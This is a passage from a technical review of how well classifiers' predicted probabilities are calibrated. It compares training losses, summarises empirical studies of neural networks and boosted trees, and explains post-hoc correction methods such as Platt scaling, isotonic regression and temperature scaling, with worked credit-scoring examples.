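Hu and colleagues used the conversion that belongs to squared error. For two classes with labels of −1 and +1, it is (F + 1)/2. For more classes they used target vectors spaced as far apart as possible and a corresponding linear formula. Averaged over five runs, squared error gave a lower calibration error on both problems they report:

| Network and images | ECE with log loss | ECE with squared error | Accuracy with log loss | Accuracy with squared error |
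|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.028 | 0.010 | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.094 | 0.068 | 79.8% | 78.9% |

The two studies thus disagree largely about the link. Two networks are a narrow basis for a general claim, but they show that squared error alone does not make a network underconfident.

Hu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, which fits their experiments less well. They prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer, trained on squared error with a penalty on its weights, approaches the true probabilities as the data increase. With ten attributes, the error bound shrinks only as n^(−1/38), where n is the number of training examples, so halving it takes about 275 billion times as much data. They add that log loss has no such guarantee when the network's scores are limited. But limiting the scores would make the predictions underconfident,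 whereas their log-loss networks were overconfident.

### Squared error through a sigmoid

If we keep the sigmoid and minimise (1 − p)² for a positive case, the original problem returns, because p never quite reaches 1 and a larger score always reduces the loss. But the slope of the loss with respect to the score shrinks much sooner. It contains an extra factor from the flattening sigmoid, so its size is 2p(1 − p)², compared with 1 − p for log loss. At p = 0.99, that is 0.0002 against 0.01. In the two-case example, the weight grows only about half as fast as under log loss.

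The slope also shrinks when a prediction is confidently wrong. For a positive case with a prediction of 0.01, the slope is 0.02, compared with 0.99 for log loss. A confident mistake therefore produces almost no correction, and training can stall. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues requires the slope to remain substantial for badly misclassified cases, so it does not cover this loss.

Hui and colleagues propose *squentropy*, which adds the average squared score of the incorrect classes to the log loss. The added term keeps those scores near 0 while the correct class's score still grows. On separable data, squentropy still has no finite minimum, but the probabilities approach 1 more slowly. In their tests, it had lower calibration error than both log loss and squared error on 26 of 32 tasks, with softmax used to convert scores to probabilities for all three.

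### Label smoothing

*Label smoothing* keeps log loss and the sigmoid but moves the targets inward. With targets of 0.95 and 0.05, the loss for a positive case is

−0.95 log p − 0.05 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.95, a log-odds of log 19, or 2.94. A higher score now raises the loss, so the best weights are finite even if the network can fit every label. The training loss can't fall below 0.20.

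This limits the damage from memorised labels. A new case that gets 0.95 and turns out negative has a log loss of 3.0, whereas at 0.9999 it would have a loss of 9.2. The cost falls on cases whose labels really are almost certain. If the network learned the smoothed targets perfectly, a case with true probability p would get

q = 0.05 + 0.9p

A true probability of 1 becomes 0.95, and 0.8 becomes 0.77. Label smoothing therefore makes a network underconfident whenever it does not overfit. In principle, solving the equation for p undoes the distortion, but only if the network has learned q rather than memorised the smoothed labels.

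### Focal loss

*Focal loss*, which its inventors introduced in 2017 for detecting objects in images, reduces the weight of cases that the network already classifies well. If p is the predicted probability of the correct class, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ log p

With γ = 0 this is log loss. Mukhoti and colleagues show that its slope equals that of log loss multiplied by

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ − 1) log p

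For γ = 3, this factor is 1.13 at p = 0.2, 0.38 at p = 0.5 and 0.004 at p = 0.9. Training therefore starts slightly faster than with log loss and then almost stops once the network is fairly confident. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, the last-layer weights were at first larger with focal loss than with log loss. The order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, about when the network trained on log loss was becoming miscalibrated.

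On separable training data, focal loss is still lowest when the predictions are 0 and 1, as Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge, so it only delays the network's move toward them. When labels are partly random, the prediction that minimizes focal loss can also differ from the true probability. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0. With two classes, the prediction that minimizes it is closer to 0.5 than the true probability is, except when the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. With more than two classes, the largest predicted probability can also be too high, but only when it is below 0.5.

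They also derive a formula that recovers the true probability. For two classes it is

p = h(q)/(h(q) + h(1 − q)), where h(q) = q/g(q)

The next table applies this formula, and the one for label smoothing, to several predictions.

| Prediction | True probability, label smoothing 0.05 | Focal loss, γ = 1 | Focal loss, γ = 2 | Focal loss, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
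| 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.994 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.997 | 0.9997 |

Focal loss distorts predicted probabilities greatly. With γ = 3, 96% of loan applicants with a predicted default probability of 0.7 default. With two classes, the distortion over the range in the table is very close to dividing every true log-odds by a constant, about 1.8 for γ = 1, 2.7 for γ = 2 and 3.6 for γ = 3.

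Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggest that focal loss can improve calibration because the underconfidence it causes offsets the overconfidence caused by memorisation. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support this, since networks that could memorise their data more easily needed a larger γ to offset the overconfidence. The γ with the lowest calibration error was 0 for a network with 8 layers, 1 for 20 layers and 2 for 110 layers. When they trained the deepest network on only a tenth of the data, the best γ rose to 3.

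The results with the exact formula fit this account. It greatly improved the deepest network on SVHN, which has more training data, and made it worse on CIFAR-10, where removing the distortion exposed the underlying overconfidence. Log loss gave better calibration than uncorrected focal loss on most of 30 further data sets. The benefit of focal loss therefore depends on matching γ to the network and the amount of data, which a developer has to do by trial and error.

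The example with two training cases puts the objectives side by side. These are the predictions after 10,000 steps of gradient descent:

| Objective | Training positive at x = 1 | New case at x = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.99995 | 0.88 |
| Squared error, raw score | 1 | 0.60 |
| Squared error through a sigmoid | 0.996 | 0.76 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Label smoothing, 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.64 |

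All five models put the boundary at x = 0 and rank every case by x. They differ only in the size of their probabilities, and two training cases are not enough to determine which model gives the right probability for the new case.

### Whether the gain survives a correction

If the objectives mainly change the size of the scores, a correction after training could have the same effect. Wang and colleagues made this argument in 2021. They reported that label smoothing, focal loss and similar methods at first gave better calibrated predictions than log loss, but that these predictions were harder to improve afterwards. The advantage disappeared once every network received a post-hoc correction. They argued that overconfidence does little harm if a correction follows, and proposed a loss that reverses focal loss. Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*,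 describe this loss as emphasising correct but underconfident predictions instead of hard, misclassified ones.

Results that Mukhoti and colleagues published a year earlier allow a partial check. They trained 11 combinations of network and data set, nine on images and two on text, and measured the expected calibration error before and after temperature scaling. The table shows the average errors, in percentage points, and the number of combinations in which each objective did better than log loss. For focal loss, they used γ = 5 when the network gave the correct class a probability below 0.2, and γ = 3 otherwise.

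| Objective | Average ECE before | Average ECE after | Better than log loss before | Better than log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 11.8 | 2.7 | – | – |
| Squared error through a softmax | 5.3 | 2.6 | 10 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Label smoothing, 0.05 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 10 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Focal loss | 4.0 | 1.7 | 10 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

Label smoothing was better than log loss almost everywhere before the correction and worse everywhere after it, as Wang and colleagues describe. One plausible reason is that it pulls every training case toward the same score, lowering the easy ones and raising the hard ones, and this erases differences that a correction would rely on. After the correction, squared error lost most of its lead over log loss, and only focal loss stayed ahead.

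Focal loss's lead in 11 out of 11 comparisons is weaker evidence than the count suggests. Several of the margins are tiny, such as 1.07 against 1.09 and 0.84 against 0.92, and ECE is noisy at that scale. Mukhoti and colleagues also chose each temperature to minimise ECE on validation data, and ECE does not measure loss of resolution. The larger gains, such as 1.8 against 5.5 on Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in many classes), are harder to dismiss and suggest that focal loss sometimes changes more than the scale of the scores.

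Before the correction, focal loss did worse than log loss in only one combination, which was also the only problem with two classes, judging whether a film review is positive. The calibration error was 9.2 for focal loss and 7.4 for log loss. With γ fixed at 3, focal loss had an error of 16.1. The best correction for this fixed version doubled every log-odds, so the network had been underconfident, as the theory of Charoenphakdee and colleagues predicts for two classes.

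More recent work still raises doubts about special training objectives. In *h-calibration*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected negative reports about label smoothing, focal loss and related methods, and noted that none of these methods has a guarantee tied to a measure of calibration. They also object that such methods require retraining the network and can reduce its accuracy. Any drop in accuracy was small in the tests by Mukhoti and colleagues, where focal loss made fewer errors than log loss in six combinations and more in five. Retraining is the more serious drawback for a model already in use, because a correction fitted to the model's outputs needs only held-out data.

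## How well calibrated networks and boosted trees have been since 2017

The networks of 2005 gave good probabilities, but Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the image networks of their day did not. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on photographs from CIFAR-100. For each image, they recorded the network's *confidence*, the probability it gave to its predicted class. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet classified more images correctly, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

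The table gives the expected calibration error before any correction, in percentage points, for four of their networks on both CIFAR collections.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 3.3 | 10.4 |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 4.5 | 15.0 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6 | 16.5 |

With ten classes, the old network was only slightly better calibrated than the new ones. The gap was large with 100 classes, where the networks make more mistakes and so have more room to be overconfident. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the error rate. On SVHN, a ResNet that misclassified only 2.0% of the house numbers had a calibration error of 0.4 points. Guo and colleagues note that, relative to its error rate, this is no better than the results on other data. Networks for text were also miscalibrated,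 with a calibration error of 8.0 points for one that sorted news articles into 20 categories and 6.6 points for one that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

Guo and colleagues also found that calibration error grew as they made a ResNet deeper or wider, and when they added batch normalisation, which keeps the values passing between layers on a stable scale. The error fell as they strengthened the penalty on large weights, even well past the strength that gave the best accuracy. This fits the idea that overconfidence comes from growing weights, although Guo and colleagues do not claim that any of these features causes it.

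When Guo and colleagues cut the learning rate of a 110-layer ResNet at epoch 250, both log loss and error rate dropped on the test images. The network then began to overfit and its log loss rose, while the error rate fell further, from 29% to 27%. Soudry and colleagues also recorded log loss rising late in training while the error rate fell.

These results do not show that the 2005 experiments were wrong, because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana selected the best-calibrated network for each problem and used two-class problems with 4,000 training cases. Johansson and Gabrielsson ran a more comparable test in 2019, using traditional networks on 25 two-class problems. Manokhin reports that they often found these networks poorly calibrated, so a small size does not guarantee that a network is well calibrated.

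### Newer image networks

If the trend of 2017 had continued, each more accurate generation of networks would have been more overconfident. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that it had not. They tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Three recent families were both accurate and well calibrated before any correction:

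- Vision Transformers, which use an architecture that researchers first designed for language
- MLP-Mixer, which consists only of plain layered networks
- BiT, a ResNet that first trains on a very large collection of labelled images

The results for BiT, which is also a ResNet, show that the ResNet design itself did not cause the poor calibration measured in 2017. Temperature scaling removes most of the difference between BiT and the older ResNets. After this correction, a 50-layer BiT network had a calibration error of 0.0185 on ImageNet, and the 152-layer ResNet of Guo and colleagues had 0.0186. The two teams used different numbers of bins, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that the older ResNets differed from BiT mainly in the overall size of their scores. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer were still better calibrated after the correction, which led Minderer and colleagues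 to suspect that architecture matters.

They ruled out some other explanations. Increasing BiT's first training set from 1.3 million to 300 million images made the networks more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. Longer training on that set made them more accurate and worse calibrated. Within most families, the larger networks were also more accurate and slightly worse calibrated.

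That last pattern is fragile, because among the BiT networks calibration error rose or fell with the error rate depending on how many bins Minderer and colleagues used to measure it. Their main results use 100 bins of about 400 images each. In a bin of that size, a perfectly calibrated network would show an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.02 by chance alone if half its predictions were right, and 0.009 if 95% were right. This noise is similar in size to the corrected errors, and it is largest for the least accurate networks.

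When Minderer and colleagues blurred, pixelated or compressed the test images, accuracy and calibration both got worse, but calibration worsened less in larger networks. At high levels of distortion, the larger networks in most families were better calibrated than the smaller ones.

For some uses, the remaining differences in calibration hardly matter. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT networks, one with an error rate 8 points lower and the other with a calibration error 0.9 points lower. They assumed that a user could set aside a network's least confident predictions for a fixed penalty each, as a hospital might send unclear scans to a doctor. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty unless the user set aside more than about 70% of the cases.

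### When no gentle adjustment would help

Błasiok and colleagues explain how networks can be well calibrated even when their predictions are far from the true probabilities. Their exact condition for perfect calibration is that no relabelling of the predictions lowers the loss. A real network meets this condition only approximately, so they prove a version for nearly calibrated models in which the predictions can be adjusted only gently.

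A gentle adjustment changes each prediction q to q + η(q). The values of η for two predictions can differ by no more than the predictions themselves do, so the adjustment never reverses their order and at most doubles the distance between them. The *post-processing gap* is the most that a gentle adjustment can reduce the expected squared error.

For a single case with outcome y, the adjustment lowers the squared error by

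(y − q)² − (y − q − η(q))² = 2(y − q)η(q) − η(q)²

With the best choice of η, the average of (y − q)η(q) is the smooth calibration error, s. The last term can only reduce the gain, so the gap is at most 2s. To see that it is also at least s², shrink that best η by the factor s. The first term then averages 2s², and the second takes away at most s². If an adjusted prediction falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it back to the nearest end only lowers the loss further. Together these steps give

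s² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2s

If gentle adjustments can barely lower a model's squared error, the model is therefore close to calibrated, and the reverse is also true. The underconfident model predicts 0.6 and 0.4 where the true rates are 0.9 and 0.1. A gentle adjustment can move its predictions to 0.7 and 0.3, which lowers the squared error from 0.180 to 0.130. The gap of 0.050 lies between the two bounds, 0.0009 and 0.060. Błasiok and colleagues prove a similar result for log loss, with adjustments that act on the log-odds.

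Whether a network is calibrated then depends on whether a gentle adjustment to its predictions would still lower the loss after training. A few extra layers can carry out such an adjustment, so if one would still help, training has probably not finished. Błasiok and colleagues prove this for an idealised method that minimises the loss plus a penalty on complexity, provided that the adjustment adds little to the penalty. They conjecture that ordinary network training behaves the same way.

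### One pass over many cases, or many passes over few

The theorem concerns the loss on new cases, but training lowers the loss on training cases. The difference hardly matters in a single pass over a very large data set, because each case appears only once and memorising its label brings no benefit. In repeated passes over a small data set, the network can lower its training loss by making its scores larger, even if this raises the loss on new cases. According to the theory, networks should therefore be well calibrated after a single pass but may be overconfident after many. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why the image networks of 2017, which fitted small data sets completely, were overconfident while newer ones are not.

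The experiments with BiT don't settle whether this account is right. A much larger initial training set did not improve calibration, which counts against the idea that more images are enough on their own. But all the BiT networks were trained further on ImageNet before the test. Minderer and colleagues also report the calibration errors for this comparison after temperature scaling, which removes most of the overconfidence that the account would predict.

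More recent work supports the distinction. According to Berta and colleagues, networks trained in a single pass over a large data set are often well calibrated, but miscalibration is still widespread where training makes many passes. This includes most training on tables, as well as *fine-tuning*, in which developers train an existing network further on a smaller data set for a particular task. Berta and colleagues cite papers from 2024 and 2025 in which well-calibrated networks lost their calibration during fine-tuning, and they attribute the loss to renewed overfitting. Fine-tuning does not always have this effect, since Minderer and colleagues found good calibration in networks fine-tuned on more than a million ImageNet photographs.

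Language models first learn to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. This is classification with log loss, usually with few passes over the data, and Berta and colleagues count language models among the networks that such training leaves well calibrated. Later training often rewards good answers instead, and a reward need not act like a proper loss. Suppose that one of two answers is right 80% of the time, and that the model gives it with probability q. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1, whereas log loss is lowest at q = 0.8. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which limits this shift but does not reverse it. Training on rewards can therefore make a model overconfident even without overfitting. A reward based on a proper loss,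 such as the squared error of the model's stated confidence, would not have this effect.

### Overconfidence in plain logistic regression

Even small, inflexible models can be overconfident. In 2021, Bai, Mei, Wang and Xiong proved that logistic regression is overconfident, and their result also covers other link functions similar in shape to the sigmoid. Manokhin gives the overconfidence of logistic regression as proportional to d/n, the number of attributes divided by the number of training cases.

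A rough calculation shows where the overconfidence comes from. Suppose the true log-odds are a weighted sum of 50 independent attributes and vary between cases with a standard deviation of 1. A lender who fits this model to 1,000 cases gets each weight slightly wrong, and together these errors add noise with a variance of about 0.24 to the log-odds predicted for new cases. The predicted log-odds therefore have a variance of about 1.24. Extreme predictions are partly due to this noise, so the true log-odds are on average only about 1/1.24, or 0.81, times the predicted ones. Of the cases given a predicted probability of 0.90, only about 85% are positive.

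With 10,000 training cases the noise shrinks to a tenth, and about 89.4% of those cases are positive. The overconfidence falls from about 5 points to about half a point, in line with d/n. In this example the overconfidence comes from estimating too many weights from too few cases, not from the loss, the link or the form of the model.

### Both families on the same tables

The closest recent counterpart to the 2005 experiments is a January 2026 study by Manokhin and Grønhaug, which tested boosted trees and networks on the same 30 two-class tables. The tables range from about 500 to about 50,000 cases. Manokhin and Grønhaug split each table into five parts and tested each of the 21 classifiers on every part after training it on the other four. This gave 150 test sets, or *folds*, per classifier.

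They ran every classifier with its default settings and prepared the data the same way for all of them, turning categories into whole numbers and replacing missing numbers with 0. This preparation hurts a plain network more than a tree. A tree only compares an attribute with a threshold, so the attribute's units do not matter, but a network multiplies the attribute by a weight, so an income in the tens of thousands can affect the output far more than an age does. The results show how the classifiers perform by default, whereas the 2005 plots showed each method at its best.

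TabICL had the best average rank on log loss before any correction, 2.5 out of 21, followed by the boosting program CatBoost at 3.8. Plain networks, naive Bayes and a method that predicts from the most similar training cases ranked lowest, and they tended to do worse than always predicting the base rate.

In May 2026, Manokhin analysed the same predictions with Spiegelhalter's Z, which tests whether a model's squared error is consistent with perfect calibration. The table compares the three best-known boosting programs with the average expected from a perfectly calibrated model.

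| Model | Share of folds where the test rejects calibration | Mean absolute Z | Median absolute Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly calibrated model | 5% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| XGBoost | 96.7% | 8.70 | 9.57 |
| LightGBM | 80.7% | 5.61 | 5.15 |
| CatBoost | 40.0% | 1.88 | 1.57 |

Manokhin counts CatBoost as well calibrated because its mean is below 1.96, the threshold for a single test. CatBoost is much better calibrated than the other two, but the first row suggests a more cautious reading because CatBoost fails the test eight times as often as a perfectly calibrated model would.

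Because Z grows with the number of cases, these values do not show how large the errors were. Suppose a model predicts only 0.9 and 0.1 where the true rates are 0.85 and 0.15. Its Z would be about 8.7 on a fold with 2,700 cases, but only about 1.7 on a fold with 100, where the test would usually miss the error. XGBoost's errors on the larger tables may therefore have been fairly modest. The three programs can still be compared fairly because they all predicted the same folds.

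The next table adds other classifiers and gives each one's average rank out of 21, where 1 is best, for absolute Z and for how well it orders the cases.

| Classifier | Kind | Rank on absolute Z | Rank on ordering cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn gradient boosting | boosted trees | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| scikit-learn histogram boosting | boosted trees | 12.0 | 6.8 |
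| LightGBM | boosted trees | 13.2 | 6.9 |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| TabICL | pretrained network | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| TabPFN | pretrained network | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| RealMLP | network | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| Plain network | network | 16.0 | 16.2 |
| TabM | network | 17.1 | 10.4 |

Calibration varies much more within each family than between the two families. All five boosting programs minimise log loss by default on two-class problems and treat the score as log-odds, so neither the loss nor the link function can explain why their calibration differs so much.

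Their other default settings may explain part of the differences in calibration. Scikit-learn's ordinary gradient boosting uses trees with at most three levels of questions and a learning rate of 0.1. Histogram boosting and LightGBM use the same learning rate but allow 31 leaves per tree. XGBoost allows six levels and uses a learning rate of 0.3. Calibration gets worse in the same order, as one would expect if larger trees and bigger steps push the scores further than the data justify. CatBoost does not fit this sequence, because its default trees also have six levels. Manokhin and Grønhaug call their study purely empirical and offer no theoretical explanation for the differences.

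The two best-calibrated networks in the table, TabPFN and TabICL, learn in advance from a very large number of other datasets. They then take the user's training cases as part of their input and predict the new cases without changing any weights. The other three networks adjust their weights to the user's data. We would expect this contrast from Błasiok and colleagues' account, but the unscaled attributes may also have hurt the plain network.

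### Which way today's boosted trees err

Manokhin reports only the absolute value of Z, so the results do not show whether XGBoost's predictions were too close to 0 and 1 or too close to 0.5. Even the signed value would give only the net balance of the two. Correcting the predictions afterwards lowered XGBoost's log loss by more than 10% but its squared error by only 5%, which suggests overconfidence, since log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily. This evidence is weak, because when most predictions are already near 0 or 1, log loss is more sensitive than squared error to both overconfidence and underconfidence.

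A *calibration slope* does show the direction. It is the slope of a logistic regression that predicts the outcomes from the model's log-odds. A slope of 1 means the log-odds are spread out by the right amount. A slope below 1 means the model is overconfident, and a slope above 1 means it is underconfident.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, report such slopes for XGBoost. Instead of the default settings, they used trees with four levels, a learning rate of 0.05, and early stopping based on a fifth of the training sample. On simulated credit records, with 100,000 applicants for training, the slopes before any correction were between 1.00 and 1.02 in five repetitions. On real records of home-equity borrowers, with about 3,800 for training, they ranged from 0.91 to 1.08 over ten random splits. Sudjianto and Burakov attribute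 this range, which is roughly centred on 1, to the small samples.

So although this program failed the test in nearly every fold with default settings, it can produce log-odds on almost exactly the right scale. The difference is probably due to early stopping and small steps, although the two studies also used different data and measured calibration differently.

A model with a good slope for the whole population can still be slightly miscalibrated for part of it. In the simulation the true log-odds are known, so Sudjianto and Burakov could look separately at the riskiest fifth of applicants. Among them, the true log-odds rose 1.04 to 1.08 times as fast as the predicted ones, a slight underconfidence. Individual predictions were less accurate than the slopes might suggest, with log-odds typically off by 0.20 to 0.23. An error of that size can turn a true default risk of 8.7% into a prediction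 of about 7% or 10%.

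## How miscalibrated predictions are corrected

A lender whose model ranks applicants well but gives them the wrong probabilities can correct those probabilities without retraining the model. *Post-hoc calibration* fits a function that maps each of the model's predictions to a better-calibrated probability. Because the function's only input is the prediction, the method works with any classifier.

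### Why the correction needs new cases

The correction function must learn from predictions and outcomes for cases that the model did not train on. Suppose a boosted classifier gives every training borrower who defaulted a vote share above 0.65, and every one who repaid a share below 0.35. The correction that best fits these cases turns every prediction into 0 or 1. If 85% of new applicants with a vote share of 0.7 default, the function cannot learn this from the training cases. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana point out that Platt scaling and isotonic regression, two of the corrections they tested, fail in this way when the model perfectly separates the two classes in its training data.

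The simplest way to get data for fitting the correction is to set some cases aside as a *calibration set*, but this leaves fewer for training. Cross-validation mostly avoids this loss. In their tests of boosting, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana split the data into three parts, trained on two and predicted the third, and repeated this until they had held-out predictions for all three. They then fitted the correction to all the predictions together.

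### Platt scaling

John Platt proposed this method in 1999 for support vector machines. It passes the score f through a sigmoid with two adjustable numbers:

p = 1/(1 + exp(Af + B))

A and B are the values that minimize log loss on the calibration set. A is normally negative, so p rises with f.

Platt also replaced the targets of 1 and 0 with softer ones. With N₊ positive and N₋ negative calibration cases, the target is (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for a positive case and 1/(N₋ + 2) for a negative case. The positive target is 0.917 with ten positive cases and 0.999 with a thousand, so the softening matters mainly in small calibration sets.

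Suppose the calibration set has ten applicants with a vote share of 0.6, eight of whom defaulted, and ten with a vote share of 0.4, two of whom defaulted. With ten defaults and ten repayments, the targets are 0.917 for default and 0.083 for repayment. The average target is 0.75 in the upper group and 0.25 in the lower one, and a sigmoid with two adjustable numbers can match both. Matching them requires log-odds of 1.10 at 0.6 and −1.10 at 0.4, which gives A = −10.99 and B = 5.49. A new applicant with a vote share of 0.7 then gets a probability of 0.90. With targets of 1 and 0, the probability would be 0.94.

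If all ten applicants in the upper group had defaulted and all ten in the lower group had repaid, fitting the sigmoid to targets of 1 and 0 would have made it infinitely steep. With the softened targets, it predicts 0.917 for the upper group and 0.083 for the lower group.

In theory, a sigmoid also converts AdaBoost's vote share to a probability, but its slope is fixed at four times the total vote weight. That slope is about 860 for the five loan applicants after 300 rounds, compared with 11 in this example. Platt scaling estimates the slope from new cases, so it does not carry over the certainty that boosting builds up on its training data.

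A sigmoid is a poor choice when the input is already a well-calibrated probability, because no values of A and B leave every prediction unchanged. For a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best-fitting sigmoid has a slope of about 5.2 and changes a correct prediction of 0.99 to 0.93. Applying the sigmoid to the log-odds of the prediction avoids this problem, because a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 then return the original prediction.

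### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the true probability never falls as the score rises. Among all functions m with this property, it picks the one with the lowest squared error on the calibration set, the sum of (y − m(f))² over its cases. The *pair-adjacent violators* algorithm finds this function by sorting the cases by score and averaging neighbours that are in the wrong order. Here is the result for eight cases:

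| Score | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

At first, each case is its own block, with its outcome as the value. The 1 at 0.35 comes before the 0 at 0.42, so the algorithm merges them into a block with their average, 0.5. The next case, at 0.48, has a value of 0, which is below 0.5, so it joins the block and the average falls to 0.33. Further up, the 1 at 0.61 merges with the 0 at 0.66. Their average of 0.5 is below the 1 at 0.55, so that case joins them too and the average rises to 0.67.

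The corrected probabilities form a staircase. Scores of 0.35 and 0.48 get the same probability, so the correction loses their order. The lowest and highest steps are exactly 0 and 1, each based on a single case. If a new applicant is given a probability of 0 or 1 and the opposite outcome occurs, the log loss becomes infinite.

*Centred isotonic regression* removes most of the flat steps. It places each block's value at the block's average score and joins these points with straight lines. In the example, a score of 0.35 is then corrected to 0.14 and a score of 0.48 to 0.44.

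### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every log-odds by a single number T, the temperature, chosen to give the lowest log loss on the calibration set:

corrected log-odds = log(p/(1 − p))/T

With several classes, the method divides the score of every class by T before the softmax, so the predicted class never changes.

If a model predicts 0.99 and 0.01 for two groups whose true rates are 0.9 and 0.1, its log-odds are 4.60 and −4.60 when they should be 2.20 and −2.20. Dividing them by a temperature T of 4.60/2.20 = 2.09 corrects both predictions. The same temperature changes a prediction of 0.999 to 0.96 and one of 0.60 to 0.55. An underconfident model needs a temperature below 1, such as 0.18 for a model that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 for the same two groups.

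Late in training, a network can lower its training loss by multiplying all its scores by a constant. Temperature scaling reverses this by dividing the scores by a constant. It leaves a prediction of 0.5 unchanged, so it does not help a model whose probabilities are all too high or all too low.

### Beta calibration and Venn-Abers predictors

Beta calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced in 2017, fits three numbers:

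p′ = sigmoid(a log p − b log(1 − p) + c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, beta calibration returns p unchanged. When a = b, it is the same as Platt scaling applied to the log-odds. When a and b differ, it can adjust high and low probabilities by different amounts. For example, a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0 lower 0.9 to 0.74 but lower 0.1 only to 0.095. These values suit a model that is overconfident only about positives.

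Venn-Abers predictors run isotonic regression twice for each new case, once with the case added to the calibration set as a negative and once as a positive. The two runs give probabilities p₀ and p₁ for that case, which the method combines into p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). If an applicant with a score of 0.80 joins the eight cases above, p₀ is 0.60 and p₁ is 1, so the combined probability is 0.71, whereas plain isotonic regression would give 1.

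Venn-Abers guarantees that whichever of its two probabilities was computed with the true label is calibrated, as long as the calibration cases and the new case come from the same source. The interval from p₀ to p₁ is not guaranteed to contain the true probability, although Manokhin and Grønhaug say it is. For example, if 100 calibration cases share one score and 75 of them are positive, the interval for a new case with that score runs from 0.743 to 0.752, but the true rate could easily be 0.80.

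### Which correction suits which distortion

| Method | Adjustable numbers | Distortion it can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling of a vote share | 2 | An S-shaped reliability curve |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Log-odds that are all too large, or all too small, by the same factor |
| Beta calibration | 3 | An S-shaped curve, its reverse, or different errors at the two ends |
| Isotonic regression and Venn-Abers | As many steps as the data support | Any curve that never falls |

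The vote shares of boosted trees have the S-shape that Platt scaling assumes. Naive Bayes predictions have the reverse shape, and Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that Platt scaling improved them but isotonic regression worked better. They also found that isotonic regression can partly correct the probabilities from single decision trees, which depend heavily on the training sample, while Platt scaling cannot.

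### The corrections of 2005

On the eight problems in the 2005 study, Platt scaling lowered the mean log loss of boosted full trees from 0.484 to 0.380, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.381. For boosted stumps, Platt scaling lowered it from 0.607 to 0.464, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.466.

Platt scaling helped more when the classes were more distinct. It cut the log loss of the full trees by about 60% on the two LETTER problems but by 5% on SLAC, where the classes overlap heavily. Vote shares near 0.5 do little harm when most of the true probabilities are also near 0.5.

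Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also compared all ten methods after correcting their predictions using 1,000 held-out cases. Boosted trees went from among the worst to having the lowest average squared error and log loss, followed by support vector machines and random forests. Neither correction affected bagged trees on average, and both made neural networks slightly worse, since neither a sigmoid nor a staircase function can exactly follow the diagonal that represents perfect calibration. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana used the same 1,000 cases both to fit the corrections and to choose the best model of each kind, which weakens the comparison.

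They also varied the size of the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases. Platt scaling did better with small sets because isotonic regression has more freedom to fit noise. Their two papers differ on the size at which isotonic regression catches up. In the paper on boosting, Platt scaling was ahead for boosted trees below about 2,000 cases. In the paper on ten methods, it was ahead below about 200 to 1,000 cases, depending on the method, and isotonic regression was always at least as good from 1,000 upwards. For boosted trees, the two corrections perform almost equally well at larger sizes, so the exact crossing point matters little. With small calibration sets, either correction worsened the predictions of methods that were already well calibrated.

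### Nearly 2,000 experiments

Berta and colleagues published *CalArena*, the largest comparison of corrections so far, in May 2026. In each of its 1,791 experiments, they fitted the corrections to a trained model's predictions on validation data and applied them to its predictions on test data, without changing the model.

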